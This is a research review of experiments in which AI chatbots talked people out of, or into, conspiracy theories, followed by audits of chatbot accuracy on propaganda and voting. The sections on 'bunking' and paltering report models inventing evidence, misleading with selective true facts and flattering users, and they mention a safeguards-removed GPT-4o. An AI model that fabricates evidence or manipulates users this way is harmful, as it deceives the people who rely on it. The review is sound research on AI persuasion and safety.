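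By subtraction, the bare warning lowered belief by about 4 points, roughly as much as the no-evidence conversation in *Just the facts*. Several minutes of stories and emotional appeals therefore seem to work about as well as one sentence saying the belief is wrong. The comparison is rough because the samples and theories differ, but it makes it less likely that the appeals themselves made the no-evidence conversation less effective. The warning result also helps address the concern that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because the warning made the researchers' view plain, yet ratings moved much less than when the chatbot supplied reasons.

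The conversations had less effect on participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs. They also produced no significant change in how favourably participants as a whole viewed Jews. But among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. This is evidence that correcting a false belief can reduce the prejudice attached to it, although it comes from a fairly small subgroup.

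About a month later, 896 of the participants returned. The debunking group's average rating was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it, and 70.3 at the follow-up. The control group's ratings also fell over the month, which narrowed the gap, and Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49 percent of the immediate effect remained. The effect was less durable than in the 2024 trial, where belief had not rebounded significantly after two months.

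Party loyalty was the obstacle to changing minds in two experiments on the 2020 presidential election. Before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in 2020. In one version of the conversation, the AI tailored its information to the participant's claim. In another, it also tailored its argument to the participant's values. Both versions lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, but adding the appeal to values made no significant difference.

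The strongest election deniers changed their views the most, whereas in the University of Maryland study, AI rebuttals rarely persuaded people to give up strongly held views. Both results may be right, because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can drop 25 points, more than most people, and still believe that fraud decided the election.

The second experiment in *Just the facts*, with 903 people and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, tested for other kinds of resistance. Compared with the control group, belief fell 9.8 points more among people who called their theory very important to their worldview and 14.7 points more among the rest, though the gap between these two groups could be due to chance. The effect was 7.3 points among those who said that nearly everyone close to them agreed with the theory. It was also smaller, though still present, among people who had heard counterarguments before and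 found them weak.

Conspiracy theories may be easier to shift than other mistaken beliefs. Boissin and colleagues included people who held a belief that most experts reject but that involved no plot, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Their belief fell by only 5 points, half as much as belief in conspiracy theories. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* also reports small effects, in two experiments with 949 and 333 climate sceptics. Rand's explanation is that most conspiracy theories are so implausible that the true account makes more sense as soon as someone hears it. If he is right, the large falls in belief in conspiracy theories are a poor guide to what a chatbot can do about misinformation in general.

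### Theories about events a few days old

An AI that relies on evidence to change minds should struggle when there is little of it. On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Pennsylvania. He left no manifesto, and his motive was unclear. Within a week, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11 percent believed it.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) began the first experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* three days after the shooting. They ran the second in September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. More was known about Kirk's killer, including messages he had engraved on bullets, but officials had released little direct evidence of his motive.

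Half of the participants discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event with references to news organisations, and a quarter debated with the AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions. Because both events happened after the models' training data ended, the researchers put a summary of news reports into the system prompt. The summary separated confirmed facts from debunked rumours and open questions. In the Kirk experiment, Gemini could also search the web to verify facts.

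| Effect of the debunking conversation | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a conspiratorial view | 472 | 1,042 |
| Belief in own theory, compared with the cats-and-dogs chat | −7.0 points | −7.5 points |
| Belief in own theory, compared with the fact list | −5.6 (−9.7 to −1.5) | −6.5 (−9.5 to −3.4) |
| Belief in a cover-up, compared with the fact list | −3.2 (−6.4 to 0.04) | −5.9 (−8.2 to −3.6) |
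| Trust in the official explanation, compared with the chat | +2.4 (−1.6 to 6.5) | +5.1 (2.3 to 8.0) |

*Figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.*

These falls are roughly half the size of those in 2024, but the samples differ. The researchers included people whose written answers were only possibly conspiratorial, and in the Trump experiment those people rated their own view at 48.5 on average, so their ratings had less room to fall. People trusted the official explanation more after the Kirk conversations but not after the Trump ones, perhaps because officials had hardly explained anything yet about the Trump case, so participants became less sure of a plot without accepting another account.

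In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the debunking conversation, and nobody quit while reading the list. The researchers counted those who quit as unchanged, but under the harshest assumptions about who left, the conversation's advantage over the list could disappear. The advantage remained in the Kirk experiment, where dropout was more even.

With recent news, the AI also gave some participants false information, although it was meant to correct misinformation. In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, even though the system prompt gave the facts of his death. Only seven of those participants counted as believers, and leaving them out barely changes the results.

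To see how the AI argued, the researchers had GPT-4o classify each of the AI's sentences and checked a sample of 300 against human raters. The AI used facts and reasoning in a smaller share of its sentences in conversations about the Trump shooting than in those about older conspiracy theories, by 9.7 percentage points. A larger share urged caution while little was known (up 7.2 points), recommended credible sources (up 6.2) and asked open questions (up 5.2). In the Kirk conversations, where more information was available, the AI argued much as it did about older theories, but talked more about the harm that conspiracy theories do.

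The AI had few facts about the Trump shooting and still changed minds. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Just the facts*, because the no-evidence instruction in that study also ruled out reasoning. In the Trump experiment, the AI could still point out that nothing supported the claim of a staged attack and that unanswered questions are not proof of a cover-up. Belief in new theories may also be easier to weaken because believers have little evidence either. The researchers did not assign tactics at random, so the experiment can't show which ones worked.

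The change of tactics can also weaken true beliefs. A specific fact, such as the temperature at which steel weakens, counts against a false theory without casting doubt on true ones, but advice to wait for more information lowers confidence in any early suspicion, including a correct one. Meyer and colleagues saw a similar effect when reflecting on doubts weakened belief in ordinary statements as well as conspiracy theories. If either shooting had involved a real plot, an AI instructed to talk people out of believing in it might have succeeded for a while. Neither experiment tested such a case.

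The follow-up surveys asked about later events, so they measured whether people had become more sceptical in general, not whether they still doubted the original theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to kill him. Among the 270 believers who returned, those in the debunking group had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt, compared with the other groups combined.

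The preregistered Kirk follow-up did not replicate this result. It asked 872 returning participants about an attack on a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan in September 2025. The debunking group's belief in a conspiracy behind that attack was only 0.5 points lower (confidence interval from 3.3 lower to 2.4 higher), which is no detectable effect. Its belief in general conspiracy claims, such as that small secret groups control world politics, was 3.3 points lower. That difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

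A further analysis found that people whose belief about Kirk had fallen more also believed less in conspiracies a month later. About 12 percent of the original change appeared in their views on the church attack and 19 percent in their general conspiracy beliefs. Costello and colleagues call this only suggestive because it compares people who reacted differently rather than randomly assigned groups. The larger, pre-registered survey deserves more weight than the smaller one, and it gives little reason to expect that debunking one rumour will protect people from the next.

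### A conversation or a good leaflet?

In the two assassination experiments, the fact lists had less than a fifth of the effect of the conversations. Subtracting the figures in the table gives a fall of about 1.4 points for the Trump list and 1.0 for the Kirk list. These lists are the closest equivalent to a leaflet, which is simpler to write than a chatbot is to run and which anyone can check before it goes out.

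These conversations may change minds partly because believers give such different reasons for their beliefs. Rabb and colleagues sorted the claims that participants made in support of antisemitic theories. For the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60 percent of the claims came from only one participant each, so no leaflet of reasonable length could answer them all.

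But a tailored answer can work without a conversation. In the second experiment in *Just the facts*, some participants described their theory and reasons as usual but then received a single message from the AI and could not reply. Their belief fell by 10.3 points more than in the control group, compared with 13.1 points for the full conversation. The single message kept about 79 percent of the effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 percent. Only 0.8 percent of participants in the single-message group quit before the final rating, compared with 5.1 percent in the conversation group. Most of the benefit seems to come from answering the person's own reasons, with further exchange adding a few points at most.

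These results don't show how a chatbot compares with the best possible leaflet. The lists gave facts about the shootings without arguing against any particular theory, and the short statements in the antisemitism and election trials contained no evidence. A stronger comparison would be a well-argued leaflet that rebuts the most common claims for one theory. It would probably do best where believers have the same reasons. For theories about the financier George Soros and the Rothschild banking family, only 31 percent of the claims were made by just one participant each, so a leaflet on those theories could address the reasons of far more of its readers than one on the Great Replacement.

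## Whether AI persuades better for truth than for falsehood

In the debunking trials, the AI was usually arguing for the truth, because most of the theories were false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues also told an AI to argue for conspiracy theories, which they call bunking. Their four experiments had 3,996 American participants. In the first two, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised belief when it argued for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against one. In the third, adding one instruction to argue truthfully cut the increase by roughly two thirds and barely affected the decrease.

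### Why the participants had to be unsure

AI could plausibly persuade better for truth than for falsehood, because true claims tend to have more and better evidence behind them, and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. If AI lets anyone produce arguments with almost no effort, the quality of those arguments should decide who is believed. But someone in a short chat can rarely check what they are told. An invented document may look as convincing as a real one, and a liar can invent whatever would convince best.

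Costello and colleagues recruited people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory, rather than having an AI talk believers out of a theory and sceptics into it. Believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, so if one group moved further, the reason might be the people and not the truth of the claim. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for and against it. A language model screened out answers that showed firm belief or disbelief, and the analysis included only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a conversation of up to ten messages in which the AI argued either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking").

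The average starting rating in the first experiment was 55, so belief could rise almost as far as it could fall. An AI fact-checker classed 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so bunking nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

The experiments had no control group, because control groups in earlier trials had hardly changed their ratings. If undecided people's ratings also drift down by about 1.4 points, as ratings did in *Just the facts*, these experiments overstate the effect of debunking and understate the effect of bunking by that much. They also leave out committed believers and firm sceptics, who may respond differently.

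### The same model arguing each side

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all of its safeguards removed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation whose staff co-wrote the paper, built this version. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o. In both studies, the system prompt allowed the model to lie. Study 3 also used the standard model, but the model was instructed to argue truthfully.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
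|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safeguards removed | Standard | Standard, told to be truthful |
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief after bunking | 13.6 points (12.2 to 15.1) | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 4.55 (2.5 to 6.6) |
| Fall in belief after debunking | 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) |
| False claims when bunking | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

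*Figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. False claims are those that an AI fact-checker with web access rated below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.*

The bunking and debunking effects did not differ significantly in size in either of the first two experiments. The confidence intervals are consistent with a gap of up to about 4 points in either direction, but not with the large advantage that the optimistic argument predicts. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of bunking conversations, the same share as the model without safeguards.

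One participant in Study 2 was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and made up evidence for it. The participant began by wondering about the effects, ended by calling for people to stand up to those in power, and rated the idea at 99 after the conversation.

In Study 1, 7 percent of the bunking group shifted by 40 points or more in the AI's direction, compared with 16 percent of the debunking group. Bunking more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes, though they noticed the pattern only after seeing the data. The scale may explain part of the difference, because people who start above 60 cannot rise by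 40 points and people who start below 40 cannot fall by 40. The average starting score was 55, so the first limit probably affected more people.

Participants liked the AI better when it was misleading them. In Study 1 they rated the bunking AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average and the debunking AI's 3.84. They also said the bunking AI gave them more new information and was more collaborative, but they judged the two about equally unbiased. People had picked theories they found partly believable, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgement, while the bunking AI could agree with it. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. The ratings in Study 2 followed the same pattern.

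The July 2026 version of the paper is inconsistent on this point. According to a paragraph that pools the experiments, participants rated the debunking AI more highly, but the abstract, the discussion and the separate results of Studies 1 and 2 all favour the bunking AI. Pooling could reverse those results only if the remaining experiments strongly favoured the debunking AI. Even if Study 3 had shown no difference, the 1,272 participants in Study 4 would have had to prefer the debunking AI by about half a standard deviation on each of argument quality, novelty and collaboration. In an earlier version of the paper, the bunking AI was also slightly ahead on novelty and collaboration in Study 3. The pooled paragraph probably has the two labels swapped, so the study-level results are more reliable.

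### Correcting people afterwards

The researchers then gave everyone in the bunking group a notice that the AI might have given them false information, and asked questions to check that they had understood it. Participants next talked to another AI, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut the false claims one by one. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. The participant whose belief in chemical spraying had reached 99 finished at 10.

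New false beliefs are therefore fairly easy to correct, at least within minutes of their creation. But people who are misled and then corrected may still believe a false theory more strongly than they would have after an honest conversation. In Study 1, people who had only the debunking conversation ended about 12 points below their starting rating, roughly 6 points lower than those whom the AI first misled and then corrected. In Study 2 the gap was nearly 10 points. Part of the gap may be because the corrective AI focused on particular false claims, while the debunking AI tried to talk people out of the whole theory.

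Conditions for the correction were also close to ideal. It came immediately after an admission that the earlier AI might have misled participants, and the second AI knew exactly what the first had told them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would normally have none of these advantages. The experiments did not measure whether the correction lasted.

### Telling the model to argue truthfully

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be as persuasive as it could but to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it argued. The average accuracy of its bunking claims rose from 67.5 out of 100 in Study 2 to 85.6, and the share of false claims fell by about three quarters. GPT-4o must have had some ability to recognise its own falsehoods, because it left most of them out when told to. The fact-checker was also an AI, Perplexity's Sonar, but earlier work had found that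 it agreed closely with human fact-checkers.

The instruction weakened bunking in two ways, which an earlier version of the paper examines in more detail. One was that the model sometimes failed to do what it was told. In about 15 percent of bunking conversations, it was judged not to be trying to persuade, compared with 3 percent in Study 2. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it presented accurate facts. Belief among these participants fell by 14.4 points, even though the model had been told to promote the theory.

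When the model did argue for the theory, it had a weaker case. That version put the average effect of all bunking conversations in Study 3 at a rise of 4.8 points. Removing the 15 percent in which belief fell leaves a rise of about 8 points in the rest:

(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 8

The corresponding figure in Study 2 was about 12. Weaker arguments therefore account for the drop from 12 to 8, and failures to comply for the further drop to just under 5, so the two contributed about equally. The earlier version describes the reduction among complying conversations as 67 percent, but 8 is 67 percent of 12, so the reduction was about a third. A reduction of a third also fits another result in that version, that debunking beat bunking by 3.2 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1) on theories for which the model was willing to argue either side.

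An operator who wants to correct false beliefs gains little or no persuasiveness by letting the AI lie. The effect of debunking was 11.0 points in Study 3, where the model had to be truthful, which was not significantly different from the 12.1 and 12.9 points in the experiments where it was free to lie. In Study 1, one of those experiments, about one in eight of the model's debunking claims was false, but it persuaded people no better.

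Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, not as a defence against a determined propagandist, who could leave it out of the system prompt. It is more useful to a well-intentioned operator whose model might otherwise exaggerate the facts to win an argument.

### Misleading people with true statements

Bunking still raised belief by 4.55 points when the model was trying to be truthful, and a few remaining falsehoods probably don't explain all of that. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model arguing that the moon landing was a hoax could point out that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, that NASA no longer has the original data tapes from Apollo 11 and probably erased them for reuse, and that nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. Each statement would pass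 a fact-check, but the model would leave out that recordings of the broadcast survive and that laboratories around the world have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back.

In the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy in each experiment, belief still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. A high accuracy score therefore doesn't guarantee that a conversation was harmless. The result doesn't prove that accurate claims persuade as well as false ones, because these conversations may have involved theories with more truth behind them, which would supply more accurate material and also be easier to believe.

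Models also slant true information without any instruction to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 fictional situations, such as a person deciding whether to buy a financial product. Each situation came with three facts in favour and three against. The model wrote two summaries of the same facts, one neutral and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to take part.

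The goal mainly changed the order and wording of the facts, and hardly changed which ones the models included. A cost of $8,900, for instance, might become "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it went against the goal. The average rose by 0.20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and by 0.30 for the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 in its reasoning mode, equivalent to 20% and 30% of the facts moving from neutral to favourable wording. The study measured only the text, so it can't show how far such changes would sway a reader.

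Models that are free to lie seem to rarely palter, or mislead with true statements, without also lying. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) allowed AI persuaders to make false claims about questions of science and logic. Among 3,563 conversations, including some with human persuaders, only 1.4 percent contained misleading statements without any false ones. If that holds more widely, a rule against lying would push models towards paltering, which is harder to police. The people who labelled the conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature they looked for. Enforcing a rule that also covered paltering would require judging the overall impression a conversation leaves, including what the model omitted.

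### Which models refuse to promote a conspiracy theory?

GPT-4o was an ageing model by 2026, so Study 4 tested four newer models on the same kind of task, with their standard safeguards in place and permission to lie. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 complied. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Its participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points, which is at least as large as the drop GPT-4o produced when the researchers asked it to debunk.

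This result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such an instruction. Capability alone doesn't produce this resistance, since the four were leading models from the same period. Such a refusal protects people even when an operator wants to mislead them, which a line in the system prompt cannot do. Only about 2 percent of the theories were classed as true, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether such a model would also argue against a true one.

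Other tests measure how often a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, in which an AI judge classifies whether a model's messages to a simulated user attempt persuasion. Costello and colleagues used the same judge to check compliance in their experiments. The judge agreed with human raters 84 percent of the time.

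FAR.AI shared its results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's account of its own work, reports that newer versions of the companies' models then made far fewer attempts at harmful persuasion. But according to FAR.AI's later *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the leading models of August 2025 still promoted conspiracy theories almost every time. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, released later, declined 15 to 20 percent of requests to persuade people of conspiracy theories or to undermine human control over AI. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests, including ones about mass murder.

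These results are not fully consistent with those of Study 4. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused, but its successor complied with Costello and colleagues. OpenAI's models went from refusing occasionally to refusing almost always between two consecutive versions. The prompts differed, and a model may respond differently to a request from researchers than to one with no explanation. Safeguards can also become stricter or looser from one release to the next.

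Developers have since replaced all four models in Study 4, so its ranking is not a guide to current products. JANUS tested the newer GPT-5.4, but on a much milder task. The model's slanted summaries don't rule out a firm refusal to promote conspiracy theories, because a safeguard against one flagrant kind of deception may not affect how a model words a sales pitch.

### What people would pass on

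A false belief does more damage if the person who holds it spreads it, so Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts. Debunking had a large positive effect on the posts and bunking had little effect, although the two had changed private belief by similar amounts.

The paper's other results suggest a possible reason. Bunking mostly left people thinking that a theory might be true, and they may hesitate to tell friends about something they are unsure of. People who have just learned why a theory is wrong have something definite to say and run less risk of looking foolish. If the same happens on real platforms, an AI that misleads people would do less harm than its effect on their beliefs alone would suggest, and one that corrects them would also help people who never spoke to it.

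But nobody published these posts. Participants knew that researchers would read them, and they had no followers whose approval they could gain or lose. The sample also excluded committed believers, who probably write a large share of the real posts about conspiracy theories. An AI could increase the spread of a theory by giving believers better material, even if undecided people posted nothing about it.

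### Who is most easily moved

In the first three experiments, people who were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general were harder for the AI to talk out of a conspiracy theory, relative to how easily it could talk them into one. An AI that argues both sides equally well would therefore tend to increase this group's belief in conspiracy theories. Trust in AI made no consistent difference. Political ideology mattered in Study 1 but not in the other two.

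Jones and colleagues asked participants 30 questions that each had one right answer, mostly about physics and probability, and had them rate their confidence. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it, which could be right or wrong. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

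The less confident people were, the more easily the adviser changed their answers. In the first three experiments, which used psychology students, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation. An adviser that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to succeed. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so part of this link may exist because advisers flattered more when the conversation already looked promising. If flattery does help, it favours an AI that agrees with what the user is inclined to think, as the bunking AI could.

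Dealing with an unreliable AI made people harder to mislead only if they were told it had been wrong. In one experiment, the AI argued for either the right answer or the wrong answer on four questions in a row. It then tried to talk participants out of a correct answer they were very confident in. When participants had seen the right answer after each question, the AI succeeded 67 percent of the time if it had been right before and 21 percent if it had been wrong. Without that feedback, it succeeded 38 percent of the time if it had been right and 48 percent if it had been wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone discussing a conspiracy theory with an AI doesn't get that feedback either.

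### Does the better evidence win?

The results of Jones and colleagues help explain why Costello and colleagues found no advantage for truth. In conversations where the adviser's record could not distort the comparison, AI advisers changed people's answers 81 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 71 percent when arguing for a falsehood. Nearly all of that gap came from confident participants. The estimated advantage for truth was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50 percent confident in their answer and about 17 points among those who were 90 percent confident.

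The reason was that confidence protected people who were right much more than people who were wrong. As confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the AI's estimated chance of success fell from 82 to 60 percent against people with the correct answer, but only from 83 to 77 percent against people with the wrong one. Costello and colleagues recruited undecided people, for whom truth had almost no advantage in either set of experiments. A person who knows why the moon landing was real should be harder to mislead than someone who has never thought about it. Even so, confidence offers limited protection if an AI can talk people out of confident, correct answers an estimated 60 percent of the time. Puzzles in physics and probability are, however, easier to argue about than events people have read about for years.

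Truth also has an advantage where the listener can check a claim by reasoning. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up 54 percent of the time. Across all the questions, AI advisers conceded in 8 percent of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood and in one of the 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. Listeners can rarely check conspiracy theories this way, because the theories usually depend on documents and witnesses that listeners can't examine during the conversation.

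This protection may also weaken as models improve. GPT-5 never conceded in its 702 conversations. The researchers had by then dropped six questions, including the one on sourdough, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 percent of its false arguments on the remaining questions.

In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 percent when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78 and 63 percent for GPT-5. The two gaps did not differ significantly, so it isn't certain that truth matters less when an AI is talking. But the AI persuaded people of falsehoods about as often as humans persuaded them of the truth. Truth's advantage in ordinary conversation may exist partly because most people struggle to make a good case for something false. An AI that can produce a fluent, detailed argument for either side removes much of that difficulty.

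*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), by contrast, had AI models argue about subjective questions and found support for the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But the study compared arguments with the models' own beliefs, which are not necessarily true. It also used debates, where an opponent can expose a lie. The undecided participants in the bunking experiments heard only one side, as people usually do when they ask a chatbot a question.

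Lying does not always help a persuader. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers told Meta's Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information in political arguments. The model became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 percentage points. The effect of lying probably also depends on the subject. Both sides of most political disputes can cite plenty of true facts, so an invented one adds little. The claim that the moon landing was faked has far fewer true facts to support it, so forbidding invention weakens the argument much more.

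The argument that truth wins because it has better evidence therefore holds only if the speaker cannot make evidence up, a condition its supporters tend to leave unstated. Undecided people did not reliably tell invented evidence from real evidence, and they rated the arguments for false theories as slightly stronger. Once the system prompt required the model to stick to accurate claims, arguing against the theories moved belief about 2.4 times as far as arguing for them. Better evidence did help then, but its advantage depended on that instruction.

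## How accurate ordinary chatbots are, and what makes them more so

Researchers in the debunking trials told the model which belief to argue against, and in the experiments on recent shootings they also gave it checked facts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't get this preparation when people use them at home. In tests reported in 2026, these chatbots rejected most of the falsehoods that researchers put to them, but their factual error rates ranged from zero to more than a third, depending on the subject and the scoring. The largest measured improvement came from giving models checked evidence to read before they answered.

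### Where an answer comes from

In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers then asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. The answer to such a question depends on the text the model learned from, the web pages it finds, the rules its developer has set and the wording of the question, any of which can introduce a falsehood.

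During training, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which includes conspiracy theories as well as the evidence against them. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of President Kennedy's assassination. Decades of books, documentaries and forum posts have linked phrases such as "grassy knoll" to both the official investigation and many rival theories, so a model may mix fact with speculation. Labelling false text as false does not reliably prevent this. In research described in Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026), models absorbed false statements from their training data despite repeated written warnings. Answers can also vary with the language of the question. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably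 in Chinese than in English, apparently because the state controls so much of what is published in Chinese.

A model trained before June 2026 has no information about the shelling, so it has to search the web. Search makes answers more current but exposes the model to whatever people have published. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as the chatbots gained web access, the share of replies containing false information rose from 18 to 35 percent, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The Decoder reports that refusals fell from 31 percent to zero over the same year.

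False answers nearly doubled, from 18 to 35 percent of all replies, but this overstates how much accuracy fell, because the chatbots also refused fewer questions. If every reply was a refusal, a false answer or a correct rebuttal, refusals fell from 31 percent to zero, and false answers rose from 26 percent of the questions the chatbots did answer (18 ÷ 69) to 35 percent. Correct rebuttals also rose, from 51 to 65 percent of all replies.

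Even when a search finds good pages, the model can misreport them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the summaries into 98,020 claims. The pages that Google cited conflicted with 4.1 percent of the claims. Another 7.0 percent did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve from those pages. Google had said that its summaries "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might".

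An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who follows the citation can't confirm it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, gives the example of a parent asking whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice. Only about half of the 24,060 statements in that study could be checked against a cited page.

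Developers' rules for sensitive subjects also affect chatbots' answers, and these rules can be uneven. In late 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues questioned seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories while posing as a casually curious user. The guardrails seemed strongest for racist theories and for national traumas such as the September 11 attacks. A chatbot that firmly rejects one conspiracy theory may therefore be much less careful with another.

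The user's wording can also introduce a falsehood. FitzGerald and colleagues asked both "Who killed JFK?" and "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", and a model that simply answers the second has accepted that the CIA did it. The question about the monastery also had a false premise, but all the chatbots in NPR's test pointed this out.

### Three audits from 2026

The monastery question was one of 30 that NPR and NewsGuard prepared from 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions for each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. In July 2026, the researchers put the questions to six popular chatbots with web access and four search engines. NPR then compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks.

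The chatbots clearly debunked the narrative in about three-quarters of 180 answers and failed to challenge it at all in 12, or 7 percent (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The remaining answers, roughly 18 percent, were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

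Search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages, or 15 percent. NPR counted a page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough for a page to pass, even though the user might never open it. This lenient standard makes the chatbots' advantage more impressive. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the failure rate. The test also covered only 15 narratives, so a few difficult ones could have changed the gap considerably.

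The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and debunked most of the narratives. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links. Its first point is fair, since the test measures how these products handle propaganda, not how often people encounter it.

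In an analysis published in August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) looked at whether publishing a correction improves chatbots' answers. It asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after its own fact-checks appeared, and recorded 39 major errors over five months. Some chatbots gave correct answers within days of a fact-check, often citing it, while others were still wrong. The 39 errors can't be compared with NPR's percentages because they are a count, not a rate. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from Full Fact's articles, because other news coverage was accumulating at the same time.

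The third audit covered practical questions about voting. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections, and NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The researchers put real voters' questions to seven AI products, including two of Google's AI search features. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

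Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products received the same number of questions, the other four were wrong or outdated about 7 percent of the time on average. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar.

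### Why the results differ so much

The same set of answers can look good or bad depending on what counts as a failure.

| Reported by | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Recent foreign propaganda | Never challenging the falsehood | 7% |
| | | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
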